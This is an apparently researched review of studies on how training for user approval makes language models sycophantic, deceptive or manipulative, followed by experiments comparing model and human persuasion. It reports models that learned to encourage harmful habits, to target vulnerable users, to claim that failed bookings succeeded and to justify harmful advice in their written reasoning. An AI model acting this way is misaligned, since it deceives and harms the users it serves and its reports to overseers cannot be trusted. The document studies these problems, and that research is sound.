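The critics are right that this was not ordinary RLHF. A developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally give the document to both models. But people who had the story still accepted far more wrong answers after the training. The critique mainly narrows the circumstances to which this result applies, and does not overturn the measurement itself. People who rate personal advice are in much the same position as a reward model without the story, because they can't see how the advice turns out.

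### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so training can only teach it what works on annotators in general. It often knows a good deal about a user, who is both the reader and the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model can use that information. (Carroll also advised on the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment.)

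The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

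| Setting | Why bad replies earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapist-like chatbot about a harmful habit | The user wanted encouragement to continue | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the booking |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | The user enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly | To leave out the drawbacks |
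| Asking about politics | The user liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medication taken from work, and the trained model called the plan "clever". Some of the behaviour was ordinary lying, but much of it used the techniques described in earlier sections. The model used framing by omission when it left out the drawbacks of smoking. When a booking failed, it sometimes raised doubts about the trip itself, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The same training also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

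At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy conversations, because many people would value hearing a difficult truth. They therefore ran versions in which only some users were vulnerable. The model received a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

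Vulnerable users get little protection from being rare, because in the formula for the optimal model, the best reply to a prompt depends on the rewards for replies to that prompt, not on how common the prompt is. If a model can recognise the vulnerable 2%, it can flatter them without losing any reward from the other 98%. Rarity can still slow the process, because a model that seldom encounters such users in training has fewer chances to learn what they reward.

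A model can learn to target vulnerable users even if their profiles don't mention gullibility. In a follow-up in which half the users were vulnerable, the model did so when the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to infer which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the rest. A model that is less able to tell users apart therefore harms more people who would never have rewarded the behaviour.

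The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This suggests that a developer who checks the reasoning only for openly bad motives could miss the harmful advice. The reasoning doesn't show whether the model intended to manipulate anyone, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the reply.

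These experiments show what a model can learn, but not how often models would learn it from real people. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. Their booking tool always failed, and harmful choices led to pleasant experiences, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also decided what the simulated users would be instructed to like, and used a small model to play most of those users. Their most important assumption, that a few real users reward bad advice, is much more plausible, since some people do want to be told that buying another lottery ticket is a good idea.

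Safety training and filtering reduced the harm in some settings, but in others they did little or led to subtler manipulation. Standard sycophancy tests were also poor at detecting the manipulation. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same after training as before, because test questions rarely resemble those users' messages.

### What real users reward

Meta trained a chatbot on reactions from real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered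 at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with no heart reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no heart reward | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

This is the cleanest evidence that approval from real users changes a chatbot's style. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. A plain "take care" might become "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth matters most to users.

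People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model therefore scored farewells as if users liked them, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing.

A rough calculation suggests that farewells contributed little to the 28% increase. About an additional 2.1% of replies contained "bye", and if including it doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Other ways of closing a conversation could add to that, but the warmer tone probably accounted for most of the increase. Real users therefore rewarded warmth, which is consistent with the first premise of the causal argument, but the repeated goodbyes came from a reward model that predicted users' reactions incorrectly.

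The researchers didn't measure beliefs or decisions, so these results don't show that the warmer chatbot persuaded anyone. The helpfulness figures come from a reward model, so they are only a rough guide to whether users got worse answers. But the heart reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it would not have prevented pleasant but false replies.

Thumbs-up ratings can also mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later account of developing conversational models at Meta, reports that users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common. They also tend to give it to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained to predict thumbs up scores long answers above questions. The developers concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and used them only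 as an additional score when ranking candidate replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training reward for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

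The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes in the update, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of users. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 points below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 points above. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, flattery loses 0.28 points and gains 0.18, so training discourages it. If the weights are equal, with both signals and users' taste for flattery unchanged, it loses 0.20 points and gains 0.30, so training encourages it.

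Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. When a model has been trained on user approval, testing it by user approval is unlikely to reveal that users like the wrong things.

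The episode is strong evidence that a leading company can unintentionally release a much more sycophantic model, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, has not published a comparison with and without the thumbs reward, and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Meta's experiment supports that explanation because its versions differed only in the weight of the user reward.

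### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Companies and campaigns may also train models to win over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The models wrote two messages at a time, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers trained each model to imitate the winning messages and, in a second, more complex method, also to predict the audience's comments.

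Models trained on comments as well as choices won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions. In most cases, they also wrote objectionable messages more often, although they were instructed to stay truthful. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found a problem before and after this training. The last column gives the average relative change when the researchers repeated the experiment, with both training methods, on an audience defined by facts such as age and income instead of by short biographies.

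| Problem | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +18% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | −6% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +9% |

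El and Zou emphasise relative changes, which can make small differences look large. Their abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is about three more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products. The 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts is more substantial, from about 17 posts to 49, but the same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts by more than a quarter.

The results look even less general with the second audience. Populism and misrepresentation increased again on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. These experiments therefore support the modest conclusion that training for an audience's choices can make some kinds of misleading rhetoric more common even when nobody asks for them.

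The simulated customers couldn't reward accuracy because they saw two pitches but not the product description. An invented detail, such as a silicone case, could therefore only help a pitch. Real customers sometimes know the product or return it when it disappoints them. El and Zou also tested one trained Llama model's sales pitches on people, who preferred them to the original model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that the simulated customers had similar tastes to real ones, but these participants were also choosing between pitches and hadn't tried the products.

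The models in this study were instructed to write persuasive text, namely advertisements and campaign statements. The results show how an audience's choices can change the techniques a model uses when its task is to persuade, but they are weaker evidence about a chatbot answering an ordinary question.

### Training on measured persuasion

The experiments so far rewarded models when someone liked or chose their replies. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, instead used data on how far arguments had changed people's minds. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. One group read neutral texts, one read texts by GPT-4, and three read texts by versions of a small Llama model from successive stages of training.

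The first version had learned from conspiracy texts. The second had also learned to imitate arguments from the dataset behind Anthropic's 2024 study of persuasion. For the third, the researchers used the same dataset to make pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' views more. They then trained the model to favour the more effective argument, using a method closely related to direct preference optimisation.

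The second version, which was trained to imitate the persuasive arguments, moved readers' attitudes 0.30 standard deviations further than the first. The preference stage added only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The experiment doesn't test whether training on approval makes models more persuasive, because nobody recorded which argument readers preferred. Its result therefore doesn't count against the causal argument. Readers may admire an essay without changing their minds, or change their minds after reading one that annoyed them. The algorithm resembles those used in approval training, but the choices it learned from didn't measure approval. To test approval with the same materials, researchers could ask readers which argument in each pair they think is better, train another copy of the model on those answers, and compare how much the two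 copies change people's opinions.

The null result is weak evidence even about the effect of persuasion training. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the arguments the model had already imitated, so there may have been little left to learn. With about 175 people in each of the two groups, the data are compatible with anything from a modest loss to a gain of about 0.24 standard deviations, nearly as large as the gain from imitation. The researchers also asked GPT-4, an old model, to persuade readers and gave it each reader's profile, but its texts moved readers no further than the neutral ones did. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their plan.

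Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite, with a clear gain from their reward model and almost none from imitation. They had far more data on people changing their minds and tested live conversations instead of fixed texts, so the disagreement is more likely due to the data and methods than to a general difference between learning from examples and learning from preferences.

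## How model persuasion differs from that of human experts

Comparing a model with a control group measures how much the model persuades people, but not whether a skilled person would have persuaded them more. Researchers have therefore also compared models with three kinds of skilled persuader: competitive debaters, who train to win policy arguments in front of judges; professional canvassers, who ask strangers for votes or donations on doorsteps or by phone; and untrained people who outperformed hundreds of others in a persuasion tournament.

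Human experts in persuasion are good at different things. A debater has to convince the judges but not the opponent, while a canvasser has to persuade the person who answers the door.

### What deep canvassers do

In deep canvassing, canvassers exchange personal stories with people instead of only presenting a case. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, found that one ten-minute conversation of this kind in South Florida reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, then tested whether the stories mattered. In 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to voters about unauthorised immigrants, in roughly these steps:

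1. The canvasser asks what the person thinks of a policy and which considerations they see on each side.
2. They exchange experiences of immigrants. Canvassers who are immigrants talk about themselves.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the person compassion when they really needed it.
4. The canvasser asks questions that let the person draw their own conclusions from these stories, and doesn't criticise hostile remarks.
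5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions, explains their own view, and asks whether the conversation changed the person's mind.

A shorter version of the conversation left out the stories but kept the arguments. The full conversation moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations more than a brief chat about something else, averaged over surveys that ran for up to six months. The shorter version moved them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. These averages include people who opened the door but declined to talk. Among those who did talk, the full conversation moved attitudes by an estimated 0.12 standard deviations.

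The full conversation also took 11 minutes instead of 5, so the extra time might have helped. But longer conversations did not work better in a second experiment. The canvassers had never done this kind of work, so the technique doesn't seem to require years of practice.

Telling people a story probably does more to persuade them than listening to them does. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which professional canvassers held video conversations with 1,485 people. It randomly varied whether the canvassers told a story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened without judgement. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) distinguishes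 several kinds of story and finds support for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the other group's experiences.

### Earlier models against ordinary people

The first live comparisons used opponents with no special skill. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a policy question for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or with another participant. GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person unless it had details such as its opponent's age, education and politics. With those details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with it were 1.81 times as high as with an ordinary human opponent. In pairs where one persuader did better than the other, this means that GPT-4 would win

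1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 64%

of the time. It's less clear that the personal details were responsible. In an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers report that GPT-4 with the details was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (p = 0.07).

In the experiment, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. GPT-4 still relied more on logic and facts, while people more often told stories, pointed out similarities, and expressed support and trust. The difference in technique therefore doesn't depend on models writing more.

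*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers, who were also playing for money, chose between two answers while a persuader argued for the right one or the wrong one. They chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers and 3.5 when it argued for right ones. The lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. DeepSeek V3, tested later, had no significant overall lead.

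Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. These people had an incentive but no training, and they may have written too little to make a case. But *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an early experiment with 4,955 people, found that GPT-4's written messages on divisive American issues were about as persuasive as those of political persuasion experts.

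### The contest with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a much more demanding test between October 2025 and May 2026, with newer models and people who had strong reasons to win. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, typically for 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model.

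| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 laypeople who did best in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 tournament conversations, four days' notice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research, five practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
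| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The debaters had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten issues that everyone argued about. In every group except the random laypeople, the best four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the models. A debater who matched the models would have earned £15 per conversation, but debaters averaged about £8.50 before coaching and £10 after it.

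The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did about as well as the selected laypeople. This doesn't mean that canvassing is poor training for persuasion. The canvassers earned £140 an hour but had no paid preparation or practice conversations, and typing to a stranger uses only some of their skills.

No individual clearly beat the models either. The best human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the models averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. These estimates adjust each person's score towards the group average, because few people held more than about 25 conversations. This adjustment makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without it, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the models' average, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive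 as the models.

The models were more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially relatively opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it, whose views had less room to shift. Human persuaders did no worse in their later conversations, so tiredness doesn't explain the gap.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

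The coaching tool let debaters chat with the models that had beaten them and read the prompts those models had used. Debaters could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what a model would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

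Coaching may have been more useful than it appears in the table. The models' 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters comes from an analysis that pools three experiments, while their 4.1-point lead over coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. When each group faces only the models in its own experiment, the lead falls from 6.0 points without coaching to 4.1 with it.

Slowing the models down had a much larger effect. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the models wrote debater-length replies and waited about as long as a debater before sending them. Prompts alone didn't control length well enough, so the researchers reset the target every day:

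next target = (E − p · M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, M is the average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

Under these limits, the models' lead over coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the same kind of model without limits. This is strong evidence that the lead depends on how much text a persuader can produce in a given time.

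The experiment doesn't show which part of throughput matters, because the limits made replies shorter and slower and also cut the number of claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Listeners rated the limited models about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much they had learned. They also enjoyed the conversation 6.4 points less, perhaps because they got bored waiting a minute and a half for two or three sentences. To separate these effects, researchers could test models that send long replies slowly and models that send short replies immediately.

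### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues favour claim density as the explanation for the difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between models and people was small and not statistically significant.

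The debaters' results suggest that something else matters as well. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation. The slowed models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. Without limits, the models made about three times as many claims as the slowed ones and gained 4.2 points. If persuasion rose with the logarithm of claims at that rate, the slowed models should have beaten the coached debaters by

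4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points

The actual difference was zero, which suggests that the debaters were more persuasive per claim than the models. Debaters may choose better claims, explain them better, or make up for having fewer claims with other techniques. This calculation is rough, because removing the limits also made the models faster and wordier.

Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but listeners hardly noticed the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

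People follow a model's advice less often after they recognise an error in it. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, some people stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They then followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people without that experience. There was almost no such difference when the persuader was human. Claims about UK policy are much harder to check than quiz answers.

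### Differences in technique

Human persuaders in the contest also argued differently from the models, reporting that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, and the models still did 6.0 points better. This doesn't show that stories are a poor choice, because persuaders may misreport their methods and may turn to stories when they know little about an issue.

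The models favored facts partly because of their instructions. They all used the information prompt in the first three experiments, so the contest can't show which techniques they would have chosen themselves. But GPT-4 also favored logic and facts in its debates with laypeople, and models in the audit of everyday replies made logical appeals about three times as often as Reddit commenters did. The prompt probably strengthened an existing tendency.

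Models can use something closer to a canvasser's approach when told to. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,358 people in which conversations built around empathy or role-play increased support for refugees, and the results held in a sample from Kenya. But in the experiments on 707 British issues, a deep-canvassing prompt worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Stories may be better suited to changing feelings about a group of people than views on a policy such as high-speed rail. The difference could also come from how well each prompt captured the technique.

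Confident wording is a less convincing explanation for the models' lead. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more words like "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, and that these words statistically accounted for part of its advantage. But DeepSeek V3 used them even more often and was less persuasive than Claude. In the contest with experts, the models used fewer of these words than people did, and also fewer hedges like "probably" and milder intensifiers like "deeply". Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead.

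The models differed from human experts both in technique and in how much and how fast they wrote, but the evidence that volume and speed produced their lead is much stronger. Slowing the models removed the lead, even though they still had the same basic instruction to provide information. Nobody has run the reverse experiment, in which models write as much and as fast as usual but use a debater's or canvasser's techniques.

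### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The model was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

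Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. The model persuaded more people to give something (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave donated an average of 12.9 pence more.

Participants gave real money, but giving away part of a small bonus is easier than paying from a bank account, and AppcoUK's past donors had given an average of about £36 each. The experiment also didn't test a slowed-down model, so it can't show whether throughput explains the model's lead here too. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

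### Judging a debate from outside

A model can also do about as well as experienced debaters in the format they train for. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. The two sides took turns arguing, and five people rated every debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors.

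Raters scored the model higher than the humans for presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. This is close to a draw, whereas the models in the later contest won easily. Those models were newer, but the task was also different. These raters weren't taking part in the debate, so a model's instant replies couldn't impress them or leave them less time to think of objections.

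Raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they picked as the winner, whether the model or a human had argued for it. Better debating may have changed their minds, or they may have favoured that side because they had come to agree with it.

### Text between strangers

The rules of the contest with experts favored the models. Participants could not paste text, which kept human persuaders from using AI but also from using prepared answers, and they could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a file of good arguments could respond much faster than the debaters did, and might come closer to matching the models' persuasiveness.

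Conversations in person could also turn out differently, since people can speak much faster than they type and can use their voice, face and reputation, but it is uncertain whether this would help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text. But a single human story on video can work well. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared discussing immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watching a video of a teacher explaining a personal reason for supporting a more welcoming policy. The researchers chose the video because it had worked well before. They could not distinguish its effect from the chatbot's, either immediately or five weeks later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so a current one might be more persuasive.

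The models' lead over experts also shrank with time, to 1.5 points in the follow-up survey five to ten months later. By then the models' effect was down to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Talking to a chatbot every day might have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test repeated conversations on the same issue.

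All the persuaders were strangers to their listeners. A doctor who has treated a patient for years, or a friend who knows why someone distrusts politicians, may need only a sentence or two to change that person's mind. The contest also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who may be better than debaters at persuading someone in a private conversation.
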